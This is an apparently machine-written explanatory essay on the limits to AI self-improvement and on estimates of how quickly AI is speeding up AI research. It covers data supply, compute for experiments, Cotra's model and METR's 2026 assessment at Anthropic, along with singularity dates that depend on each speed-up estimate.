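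Data are a less definite limit. A 2024 estimate put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the amount used to train openly documented models a year later. Developers can also train models without using up text, by having them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, but this works best when a program can check the answer. Ord suggests that progress may level off where no such check exists, and METR's results on judgement are consistent with that. A singularity date fitted to results in coding and mathematics may therefore not apply to other work.

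The time needed for experiments is the limit most directly relevant to self-improvement. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that AI lets researchers write and debug code in hours instead of days, but that testing an idea still takes time on a large cluster of chips, so faster researchers increase demand for the same hardware. O'Shei gives no figure for how much this slows progress.

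Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how to estimate how much faster researchers must work for overall AI progress to double. AI progress comes partly from using more computing to train models and partly from better software. Suppose each supplied half of past progress. If computing keeps growing at its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Suppose also that software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments, growing as the square root of each. Researchers must then work nine times as fast to triple the pace of software progress.

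| Overall pace of progress | Software progress needed | Speed of researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

If growth follows a power law towards a date, the growth rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. In this example, each doubling takes about five times as much research work as the last, before allowing for good ideas getting harder to find. Cotra, who does allow for that, roughly guesses that researchers need to be about ten times as fast to sustain a doubled pace. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses only about 3.5 times. These figures differ by a factor of almost three, so nobody yet knows how much this effect slows progress. In Cotra's model, it never stops progress completely. If some experiments can't run any faster however many researchers there are, the limit is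 much stricter.

### AI research at twice the pace

The best current evidence on whether these limits already dominate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

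The central estimate is 1.9 times the old pace (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the finding weakens the argument that experiments and chips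 must already be holding progress to its old pace. It also directly concerns the feedback from AI into AI development, which a curve fitted to test results can't show.

The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so a doubled pace on the index corresponds to a doubled percentage growth rate in the time horizon. This doesn't imply that growth is heading for a singularity. But if the growth rate follows m/(tc − t), its rise between the two periods determines the singularity date tc, regardless of the value of m.

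| Speed-up in the year to October 2026 | Singularity date if growth follows a power law |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2039 |
| 1.4 times | mid-2029 |
| 1.5 times | late 2028 |
| 1.9 times | autumn 2027 |
| 2.8 times | early 2027 |

The estimates span twelve years. The early dates are consistent with Cotra's warning that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive. All the estimates depend on the assumption that the pace rose smoothly and will keep rising. If AI tools instead raised the pace of research once, to a new steady level, no date can be inferred from the same measurements.

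Another year of data could help to distinguish power-law growth from a single increase in pace. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.5 so far, a power law predicts about 2.5 times the old pace in the year to October 2027, while after a single increase the pace should still be about 1.5 times the old one.
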